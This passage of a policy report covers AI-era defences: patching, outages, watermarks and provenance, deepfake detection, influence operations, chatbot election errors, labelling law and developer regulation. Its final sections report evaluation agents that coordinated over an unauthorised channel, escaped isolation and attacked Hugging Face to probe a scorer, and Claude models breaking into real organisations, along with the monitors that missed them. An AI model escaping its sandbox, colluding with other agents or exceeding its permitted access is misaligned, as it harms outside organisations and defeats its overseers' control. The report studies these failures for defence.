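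The long-run outcome depends heavily on whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined a private collection of unknown flaws and estimated that outsiders discovered only about 5.7% of them within a year. At that rate, an attacker with 100 secret flaws would still have 94 a year later. If AI raised the rate to 50%, only 50 would be left. There is some reason to expect a rise, because AI models tend to get the same things right and wrong. That similarity weakens a stack of AI safeguards, but here it would help defenders, whose models may already have found the flaws that an attacker's model can find. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for searches with current AI.

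The other deciding factor in the balance between attackers and defenders is whether fixes reach the machines that need them. Firefox updates itself on most computers within days, while a hospital scanner may run the same software for ten years. AI is probably already making well-maintained software safer and unmaintained software more dangerous to run.

The Washington participants expected attackers to respond to better software by targeting people instead. If software flaws become rarer, deceiving an employee becomes an easier way in than finding a flaw, and AI is good at imitating voices and writing styles. Security keys and strict rules for resetting accounts would then protect a hospital more than another tool for finding bugs.

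### The outages of November 2026

Faster patching has its own risks, since a patch can stop a working system. Several large organisations suffered outages within a week in November 2026. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, collected the explanations:

| Date | Organisation | Disruption | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and workplace tools worldwide | Partly a failed server upgrade; the company later found a defect in a network fix that it had begun to install in the summer |
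| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Flights grounded across the United States for over four hours | A malfunction in the agency's network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Delayed payments | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | App Store and music service | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | Sign-ins to its website and app | A technical issue |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Internal network for classified communication | Security patches, according to the director of national intelligence |

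The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft added that AI had not caused its outage. A cyberattack on an unclassified CIA system came to light later that month, but officials did not link it to the outages.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed security patches for the NSA's outage only, saying that patching after the PHP alert had caused some systems "to not come back up" as expected. Several unnamed sources gave the same explanation in CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. The NSA mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance", which is compatible with Clayton's account. The disruption lasted three days, according to *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026). AI contributed indirectly,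 through the review that had made the PHP flaws urgent.

The NSA outage, which people have cited as an example of what hurried patching can do, came 27 days after PHP's developers released the fixes. It is good evidence that patches can disable important systems, but weaker evidence that haste was to blame. The security company CrowdStrike provided a clearer case in July 2024, when it sent a faulty update to its customers all at once and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

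The usual precaution against a faulty patch is to install it on a few machines first and wait. If the faster hospital in the patching example tries each patch on 20 of its 2,000 machines and waits a day before continuing, the share of machines exposed on day 5 rises from 31% to about 40%, but a patch that stops machines from restarting affects 20 of them instead of hundreds. The wait is justified for most systems. When attacks have begun, though, a hospital may reasonably skip it for machines reachable from the internet and keep it for those that patients' lives depend on.

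Hospitals cannot patch some systems without interrupting care. For these, the open letter recommends "compensating controls", meaning other protections that make an unpatched flaw harder to reach. An old scanner, for example, could sit behind a firewall that lets it exchange data only with the image archive.

### Organisations and countries that cannot keep up

Achieving a three-day half-life requires a complete list of machines, people to test patches and the authority to interrupt other work. Many hospitals have none of these. The Washington participants thought that organisational obstacles held back defenders' use of AI more than technical ones did. Security staff already receive more alerts than they can read. Regulated organisations may also have to explain each automated decision and pay to connect new tools to old systems.

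OpenAI and its co-signatories acknowledge that security teams in critical infrastructure have long lacked resources. They ask governments to give hospitals, water utilities and local authorities access to capable defensive AI and practical help in using it. The practical help may matter more, because if a model finds 400 flaws in the network of a hospital with two technicians, they will be unable to fix most of them.

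Such an organisation does better to begin with measures that don't depend on speed. An offline backup and printed procedures protect it equally well whether an exploit takes a month or an hour to appear. Security keys for the few administrator accounts cost little, and automatic updates suit ordinary office computers, where a bad patch is a nuisance but doesn't endanger patients. Moving to software that a large supplier runs and patches can also help, but it creates a shared point of failure, as Microsoft's customers found on 11 November.

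The World Economic Forum surveys business leaders and security specialists each year for its *Global Cybersecurity Outlook*. In the 2026 edition, 31% doubted that their country could cope with a major cyberattack or similar incident, up from about a quarter a year earlier. Confidence was high in the Middle East and North Africa and particularly low in Latin America and the Caribbean, according to Computing's *Cyber fraud and geopolitics reshaping global threat landscape, warns WEF*. In the 2025 edition, 42% of respondents in Latin America and 36% in Africa lacked confidence in their country's response to an attack on critical infrastructure, compared with 15% in Europe and North America.

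The survey measures respondents' confidence, which is not the same as preparedness. A recent attack may lower people's confidence just as it prompts their government to improve its defences, and respondents elsewhere may be confident because their defences have not yet been tested. Still, the regional differences are a reasonable warning that some regions are less able to respond than others. Attackers who automate the search for victims have little reason to spare poorer countries, because a ransom from a small clinic that was once hardly worth a criminal's time may be worth a few dollars of computing.

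## Protecting public information from AI-generated deception

Like a cyberattack, a false report passes through several stages before it does harm, and defenders can act at each one. Someone creates it, publishes it and spreads it, and some people believe it. Unlike data backups, however, most protections for public information work by telling people something, which they may ignore or misunderstand.

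| Stage | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Watermarks and signed records of origin | Deceivers can choose tools that add neither |
| Publication | Detection and labelling by platforms | Detectors miss new kinds of fake, and labelled content still persuades |
| Spread | Removal of coordinated accounts | Operators open new accounts elsewhere |
| Belief | Correction by news media and officials | Corrections often arrive after most of the audience has gone |
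| Before any of these | Media literacy and advance warnings | Effects are small and fade |

### Watermarks and signed records

A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes one for text. Before the model picks each token, the software uses the previous token and a key to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, and makes green tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can check for it by counting the green tokens.

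If a watermark makes a model favour a "green" half of the vocabulary, unwatermarked text of *T* tokens still contains about *T*/2 green ones, with a standard deviation of √*T*/2. A passage of 200 tokens with 140 green ones is 5.7 standard deviations above the average, which would happen by chance about once in 100 million passages. A comment of 20 tokens with the same proportion has 14 green ones, and chance alone produces at least that many about 6% of the time. A watermark can therefore identify an article with near certainty but provides only weak evidence about a short comment.

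Google uses a related method, SynthID, in its Gemini models. In *Scalable Watermarking for Identifying Large Language Model Outputs* (2024), Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues compared nearly 20 million watermarked and ordinary answers and found that users rated the two about equally. Preventing removal is harder. Paraphrasing the text with a second model can remove the watermark, and people who run an open-weight model can switch it off. Hanlin Zhang and colleagues proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that, under fairly mild assumptions, a determined attacker can remove any watermark without spoiling the content.

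A signed provenance record is a separate piece of data, attached to a file, that lists where the content came from and how it changed. Under the most widely used standard, C2PA, a camera or editing program computes a hash, a short code that changes if the file changes. It then signs the hash with a private key, together with details such as the date and the device. Anyone can check the signature against a public certificate. If someone alters the file without adding a new signed entry, the hash no longer matches.

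A watermark often survives compression or a screenshot, but it contains little information and provides only statistical evidence. A signed record is exact and detailed, but a screenshot doesn't preserve it, and many platforms strip it from uploaded files. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with a signed record to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, in a notice in the description. Developers can use both methods together, so that if a platform removes the record, the watermark can be used to find a stored copy.

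### Why it may be better to mark what is genuine

Marking AI-generated fakes depends on the cooperation of the people who make them. Propagandists gain nothing from a mark and will avoid tools that add one, so an unmarked picture may still be fake. News agencies and election offices want people to recognise their material, so they have a reason to sign it, and a forger would have to steal their signing key to imitate the signature.

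The difficulty is that most genuine pictures have no signature either. Suppose that 1% of the pictures in circulation are fake and that none of the fakes has a valid signature:

| Share of genuine pictures with a signature | Chance that an unsigned picture is fake |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 50% |

Until nearly every camera digitally signs its pictures, a missing signature will be little evidence that a picture is fake. People who learned to distrust unsigned pictures would reject many real ones, including those from witnesses who have old phones or must stay anonymous. A single institution can benefit from signatures much sooner. If an election office signs every notice it issues and the public knows this, people have reason to suspect an unsigned notice from the first day.

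A signature also proves only where a photograph came from, not that the claims made about it are true. A genuine photograph of a flood can appear with a caption that names the wrong country. Signing equipment can also be flawed. In September 2025, Nikon revoked its certificates after a photographer found that a multiple-exposure setting let one of its cameras put a valid signature on a picture it had not taken.

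### Detectors and labels on platforms

When content carries no mark, a platform has to look for other traces of AI. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Nuria Chandra and colleagues collected genuine material and deepfakes that had circulated in 2024, then ran leading open-source detectors on them. They scored the detectors by area under the curve (AUC), for which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Compared with older benchmarks, scores fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. A detector that loses half of a nearly perfect score is no better than guessing. Commercial detectors and models retrained on the new material did better, but neither matched human forensic analysts.

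Later results are mixed. Microsoft's *How Good Are Humans at Detecting AI-Generated Images?* (2025) reported that people were right in 62% of about 287,000 judgements, while the company's own detector was right more than 95% of the time. That detector has not yet been tested on material that others collected from real use, which is the test that the open-source detectors failed. In January 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, showed three popular chatbots videos from OpenAI's Sora generator after removing the visible watermark. The chatbots failed to recognise between 78 and 95% of the videos as artificial. Chatbots are not specialised detectors, but many people would ask them.

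Labels are supposed to tell viewers what a platform knows about a video. In *Deepfake Detection with and without Content Warnings* (2023), Andrew Lewis and colleagues showed people five videos and warned them that at least one was a deepfake. The warning raised correct identification from 10.7% to 21.6%, an often-quoted result, but somebody who chose one of the five at random would have been right 20% of the time. We therefore learn more from this result about how poorly people act on a general warning than about the effect of labels on particular videos.

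Labeling a message as AI-generated may not make it less persuasive, even when people believe the label. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy. They told some participants that AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. Of those who saw a label, 92% believed it. The messages moved opinion by almost ten percentage points on average, with no significant difference between the groups.

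Labelling an argument as AI-generated may not make it less persuasive, since an argument can be good whoever wrote it. Warnings can also fail for video, where a label should matter more because the video serves as evidence that something happened. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026), Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky found that a fake confession still affected people's judgement of guilt after a specific warning, even among people who believed the warning. Bengio and colleagues conclude that labelling has not proved effective at reducing manipulation, and that people who know AI well or use it often are deceived just as easily.

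Platforms leave much AI-generated content unlabelled. When the publication Indicator posted 516 AI-generated items on several large platforms in 2025, the platforms labelled only about 30%. Labels still help people who want to know whether content is AI-generated, but defenders should not rely on them to stop that content from persuading people.

### Removing accounts and correcting claims

Like AI developers, platforms can look for signs that one operator controls many accounts, such as shared devices or identical posts within the same minute. Companies can also use each other's findings. OpenAI's 2024 investigation of a Russian network called Stop News began with clues in a report by Meta, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2024). But operators who lose their accounts can move to another company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links an operation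 that Anthropic had found on its models to an actor whose accounts OpenAI had closed the year before.

Corrections work well on people who read them. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom for *The Global Effectiveness of Fact-Checking* (2021). The fact-checks reduced false beliefs by 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. Reading the false claims increased false beliefs by less than 0.07 points.

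Corrective notes on social media posts do less to limit the spread of false information than they could because they appear too late. In *Community Notes Reduce Engagement with and Diffusion of False Information Online* (2025), Isaac Slaughter and colleagues studied 40,074 posts on X for which users had proposed corrective notes. Attaching a note reduced subsequent reposts by 46.1%, but reduced reposts over the post's whole life by only 11.6%. The ratio of these figures suggests that only about a quarter of the reposts were still to come when the typical note appeared. If notes appeared when half the reposts were still to come, the same effect would prevent about 23% of all reposts, twice as many as now.

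### Media literacy and advance warning

Media literacy education can begin before a false claim appears. In a well-known trial, Andrew Guess and colleagues showed people short tips on spotting false news, then measured how much more accurate they rated real headlines than false ones. *A Digital Media Literacy Intervention Increases Discernment* (2020) reports that this gap grew by 26.5% in the United States and by 17.5% among highly educated people in India. The effect was still measurable several weeks later in the American group but not in the Indian one. The tips had no effect in a mostly rural part of northern India.

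Prebunking warns people about a false claim, or about a manipulation technique, before they meet it. It is modelled on inoculation, so people see a weakened example along with an explanation of the trick. *Psychological Inoculation Improves Resilience against Misinformation on Social Media* (Roozenbeek et al., 2022) reports tests of short prebunking videos, including a field study with 22,632 YouTube users. Within a day of seeing a video as an advertisement, viewers were about 5% better at recognising the technique. Each view cost about five cents. If the result means five more correct answers per hundred viewers, each additional correct answer cost about a dollar. That is cheap, but a correct answer to a quiz question doesn't show that someone will resist a clever lie a month later.

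Rakoen Maertens and colleagues ran five experiments with 11,759 people to test how long inoculation against misinformation lasts (*Psychological Booster Shots Targeting Memory Increase Long-Term Resistance against Misinformation*, 2025). Text and video inoculations could remain effective for a month, while the effects of games faded faster. Reminders slowed the decline. A government that warns voters in spring about an autumn campaign should therefore plan to repeat the warning.

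AI may help people write warnings quickly enough to keep up with new rumours. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested AI-written prebunking articles and chatbot conversations with 5,432 registered American voters in the two weeks before the 2024 presidential election, then ran a second wave with 4,385 in mid-November. The whole trial lasted 22 days, which is too short to show whether such warnings would remain effective through a long campaign.

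None of these trials used large volumes of modern AI-generated content, and Bengio and colleagues find limited evidence that better AI literacy reduces manipulation. Techniques such as false urgency or scapegoating don't depend on who writes the text, which is a reason to expect the training to carry over to AI-generated text. Advice to look for strange hands or robotic voices will become outdated sooner as AI improves.

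### When distrust spreads to true content

People who learn to doubt false reports may come to doubt true ones as well. In *Prominent Misinformation Interventions Reduce Misperceptions but Increase Scepticism* (2024), Emma Hoes and colleagues tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. They found that all three lowered belief in true claims as well as false ones. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found a similar problem with AI labels in a 2024 study of 4,976 people. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or written by humans. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling headlines false.

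A campaign against false news can do more harm than good if it also makes people doubt true news, because most people see far more true news than false. Suppose someone reads 95 true reports and five false ones. If the campaign makes each false report 10 percentage points less likely to be believed, it prevents half a false belief on average. If it also makes each true report two points less likely to be believed, it prevents 1.9 true beliefs on average.

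Beliefs should not all count equally, because believing one false report about the date of an election may do more harm than doubting several true reports about a minister's travel plans. More importantly, the side effect depends on what people are taught. Altay and colleagues found in another 2024 study that tips on recognising reliable news improved discernment and increased trust in traditional media. Signatures on genuine content have the same advantage, because they give people a reason to believe it.

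Politicians can also exploit distrust by dismissing true scandals as misinformation, and the benefit they gain is called the liar's dividend. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this tactic in experiments with over 15,000 Americans. Politicians who used it gained support when the evidence was a written report, but mostly not when it was a video. The experiments ran from 2020 to 2022, before convincing fake videos were easy to make, so video may now offer less protection against this tactic. A signed original recording would restore some of that protection.

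### The Russian and Iranian operations of 2026

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two influence operations that tested nearly all of these layers. The company named the Russian one Dark Clark, after Mia Clark, the invented head of a research centre in Latin America. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that the centre published more than 60 articles, many of them original work by local researchers who did not know they were working for Russians. The campaign mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation.

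AI played a modest part in the operation. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) explains that the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, and less often to generate fakes. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that they used it to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

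Some of the fakes spread widely. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, describes a video that falsely accused Ecuador's government of recruiting citizens to fight for Ukraine. Lupa Media's fact-checkers examined the video in March. During protests in Bolivia in May, the government denied a claim, made in a fake recording of a water company employee, that it was about to cut off La Paz's water supply.

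The operation's greatest success needed hardly any AI. The operators posed as an education authority in Lima and emailed schools telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported on one event, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament proposed banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

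The Iranian operation, which may have been the work of a company for hire, pitched articles about the war between the United States and Iran to small and medium-sized outlets under the names of seven invented journalists. About a dozen outlets published or republished almost 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. The operation used ChatGPT to improve the articles and draft its messages to editors. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled to write such authentic-sounding English a few years ago.

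OpenAI rates the reach of influence operations from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale. The Russian operation was the first it rated 5. It gave the Iranian articles a 4 and a batch of Iranian social media comments a 2. Most earlier operations did not spread. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), for instance, found no meaningful breakout by a Chinese campaign against American data centres. Across 30 operations, those that placed stories in real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

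The scale measures where a story spread, not how many people believed it. A story can score a 5 if a public figure reacts to it. The Iranian articles drew few comments, even though one of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers. The operators' own reports are unreliable because the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

Fact-checkers and officials responded first, but each saw only a single fake and could not tell who had made it. OpenAI linked the fakes by examining the accounts, which was easier because the operators had written their internal reports in ChatGPT. The company would have seen much less if they had written the reports by hand or with a model on their own computers.

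Marking AI-generated content when it was created would have done little, because human researchers wrote much of the Russian centre's work, and the Iranian operators had AI polish articles that editors then published under a human name. Simple checks would probably have done more. A school could have phoned the education authority, and an editor could have asked an unknown contributor for a video call and the name of a previous employer. AI can help an impostor pass even these checks, but at greater expense and risk.

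OpenAI's disclosure came seven months after the Ecuadorian fact-check and 15 months after the first Iranian article, although the company may have closed some accounts earlier. By then the school events had taken place and the politician had reacted. Late exposure still has some value, since the Middle East Monitor, which had published at least 21 of the articles, took down the false authors' pages. But another persona's posts on the American site Daily Kos were still online when NPR reported the story. An earlier Russian front, the International Burke Institute, also kept its website running after OpenAI exposed it in August, according to CFR's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. Closing an account stops further help from one AI company but doesn't remove material that has already been published.

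### Wrong answers without an adversary

Chatbots can also mislead voters when nobody is trying to deceive them. About half of American adults use chatbots, and 42% of those users, or about a fifth of all adults, search for information with them, according to a Pew survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026).

Before the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good had researchers ask seven chatbots and AI search tools common voter questions. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have caused someone to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that, for questions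 about how to vote, Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten.

Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its programming interface. The researchers said they had compared Claude's answers there with those on its website and found them similar, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). ISD ran a separate test in September and judged that 12% of answers to general questions in English could mislead voters (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). One model, Muse Spark, twice gave the wrong date for the election. The two tests used different questions and standards, so ISD's higher figure does not mean that chatbots improved between September and October.

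At a rate of 5.9%, a million voters who each asked one question would receive 59,000 potentially harmful answers. Many of those voters would check elsewhere or already know the right answer. Chatbots also seem to inform people on the whole. In the British research behind AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, people who looked into political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as people who searched the internet. But explaining a policy debate is a different task from giving a registration deadline, which is useless if it is wrong by a week.

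Watermarks, account removal and prebunking do not help against this kind of error. The obvious remedy is to direct voters to their state's election website, but States United Democracy Center (2026) found that chatbots did this less than half the time. Refusing to answer is safer than guessing only if the refusal includes a link to that website. In the October test, 32% of voting questions in Spanish produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

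An adversary could exploit the same weakness. Of the sources the chatbots cited, 17% were local or regional news, and some campaigns already write material in the hope that chatbots will repeat it. A chatbot could therefore pass on an article planted in a small outlet to readers who trust the chatbot and have never heard of the outlet. Nobody has shown that the Iranian articles reached readers this way.

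### Labelling law and free expression

Several governments now require some form of marking:

| Place | Main duties | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Developers mark AI output in machine-readable form; those who publish deepfakes disclose them | 2 August 2026; for marking by generators already on the market, 2 December 2026 |
| China | Visible labels and hidden metadata; platforms check for both | 1 September 2025 |
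| South Korea | Developers and services tell users about AI-generated output | 22 January 2026 |
| India | Platforms label synthetic media, and remove unlawful content within three hours of an order | 20 February 2026 |
| California | Large developers add hidden marks and offer a free detection tool; large platforms display provenance data | 2 August 2026 for developers; 1 January 2027 for platforms |

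Article 50 of the AI Act sets out the EU's duties. A July 2026 law postponed other parts of the Act but gave older generators only four extra months to start marking their output. That period ended on 2 December. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). National authorities may interpret the article differently, but companies that sign a code of practice completed in June can use it to show that they comply, as Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* explains.

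The Act does not require a mark when AI only helps with standard editing, or a disclosure on text about public affairs if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. The Iranian articles, which AI had polished and editors had accepted, might well have qualified for both exceptions. Operators who use false names will not obey a labelling law anyway. The law's practical value is that it makes large, law-abiding companies build marks into their tools, so deceivers have to remove the marks or use other tools.

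Broader controls, such as bans on deceptive political content, face a serious free-expression objection: satire and exaggeration are ordinary parts of politics, opponents can answer false speech with more speech, and platforms facing penalties will remove lawful posts to be safe. A three-hour deadline like India's leaves platforms little time to assess posts before removing them. In 2024, California passed a law that prohibited distributing materially deceptive AI content about elections and required parodies to carry a prominent disclosure. The maker of a parody of Kamala Harris sued. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law that October, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck it down in August 2025.

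Defenders of regulation can reply that some falsehoods are easy to define and can do harm before anyone answers them. For example, a message that gives the wrong polling day or impersonates an election official can keep people from voting. A rule limited to such cases would threaten satire much less, but it would not cover most political deception, including nearly everything that the Russian and Iranian operators published. Rules against covert networks of false accounts would also threaten satire much less, because they concern behaviour rather than opinions.

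The case for wider powers also assumes that officials will use them honestly. Bolivia's government could truthfully deny the fake recording about La Paz's water. But a government with the power to order such recordings removed could also order the removal of a genuine one by calling it AI-generated.

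## Assigning responsibility for the layers and testing them

A layered defence depends on organisations that cannot do one another's work, such as the AI developer that trains a chatbot and the hospital that checks its own backups. These organisations have different owners, budgets and legal duties, and often know little about one another's protections.

| Who | Layers they control | What they usually cannot see or change |
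|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Training, refusals, filters, account checks, tests before release | Downloaded models; a victim's network |
| Cloud or hosting company | Access to rented computers and hosted models | What customers use the computers for |
| Online platform | Accounts, labels, removal of posts | Other platforms; the AI service behind a post |
| Infrastructure operator, such as a hospital | Logins, patches, network segments, backups | The attacker's model; flaws in suppliers' software |
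| State | Law, public warnings, emergency help, funding | Most private systems, unless a law or an agreement gives access |

In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) likewise say that developers, businesses that deploy AI agents, cloud companies and open-source projects share responsibility for making agents secure, and that none of them can do it alone.

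Gaps open when one organisation assumes that another has covered a danger. For example, if an attacker runs a downloaded model on rented chips, only the hosting company could notice. It can measure how much computing a customer uses, but it often cannot see the purpose and has few legal reasons to look.

One organisation's safeguards can also obstruct another's defence. After AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. The providers' filters blocked the work because the evidence contained real attack commands, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. It advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident. A commercial model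 would also work, but only if its developer has vetted and approved the defender in advance.

### Duties in force and due

Most new AI safety rules apply to developers:

| Instrument | Status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Assess and reduce large-scale risks, secure the most capable models, report serious incidents |
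| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026; voluntary | Internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December 2026; minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 |

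The European Commission can now inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026). Under the Code of Practice, developers have two to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm. New York's RAISE Act covers large developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

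Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have accepted the White House deadlines. The companies have to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the first auditors may have no common standard to apply. The companies have only promised to meet the deadlines, and missing one would not break the law.

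These rules may not cover incidents that happen during testing. Under California's SB 53, loss of control of a model is a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer can also count, but only if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, so it is debatable whether the law required a report.

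Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such tests outside the EU's AI Act, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The European Commission seems ready to dispute that. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month.

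Few of the new rules apply to the layers outside AI companies, though older laws cover some of those layers. EU cybersecurity law requires many hospitals to report incidents, and the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess risks to elections and pay for annual independent audits. But no instrument in the table requires anyone to test a developer's filters, a platform's account checks and a hospital's backups against the same attack.

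### What failed in the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could attack software. It intended each agent to work alone, in a closed environment without internet access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents instead exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked. In their reasoning, the agents assumed that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. The scorer didn't check for this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

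OpenAI deliberately ran the models without the filters that block cyberattacks in its products, so that it could measure their full abilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the evaluation also lacked the products' usual instructions, an automatic reviewer of risky actions, and the monitors that read models' written reasoning in much of the company's other work. The defence therefore relied almost entirely on isolation.

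The three barriers isolating the agents, which were separate machines, a block on internet access and no means of contact between agents, shared a weakness. The agents all downloaded software packages through the same internal service, many of them with the same login, and that service could reach the internet. Agents left messages for one another on the service, and previously unknown flaws in it gave them a way out.

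People noticed parts of this well before the break-in:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message channel, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled later alerts did not learn how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it |
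| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded the shared service, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI took the service offline and revoked logins; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents regained internet access and set up a new message channel | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July |
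| 19–20 July | An alert revealed an attack on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the evaluation, found the link to Hugging Face and told the company |

Detection thus worked better than the decision to stop. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that the June responders had even traced the activity to agents using the shared service to exchange messages and reach other systems. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found stolen logins among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face recognised two of them as ones it had already replaced.

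In June, the run continued by default, but OpenAI has since changed its rules so that when monitors raise the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training by trial and error and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It is building more isolated environments, and network controls that should prevent one compromised service from opening a route to the internet. Hugging Face, where the intrusion had spread over a weekend, now alerts a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

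OpenAI believes that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because engineers improved the monitors using what they learned from this incident, and an alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it.

In a later test, giving the models ChatGPT's standard instructions and software reduced their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold in some cases. If a hundredfold reduction had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained. Those seven would still have been intruders, but they might have achieved far less, since METR found that the agents reached some milestones only by cooperating.

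Checking beforehand that each task has a solution is a much simpler precaution that might have helped as much. It would remove one of the main reasons for agents to look for another way to finish a task. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message channel.

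### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records of 141,006 test runs. The review, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. In August, staff found a fourth, from January. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

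All four incidents happened in test environments built by one contractor, Irregular. A misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic had left the internet connection open, so Claude did not have to break out of isolation, as OpenAI's agents had. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", which was the configuration of the environment.

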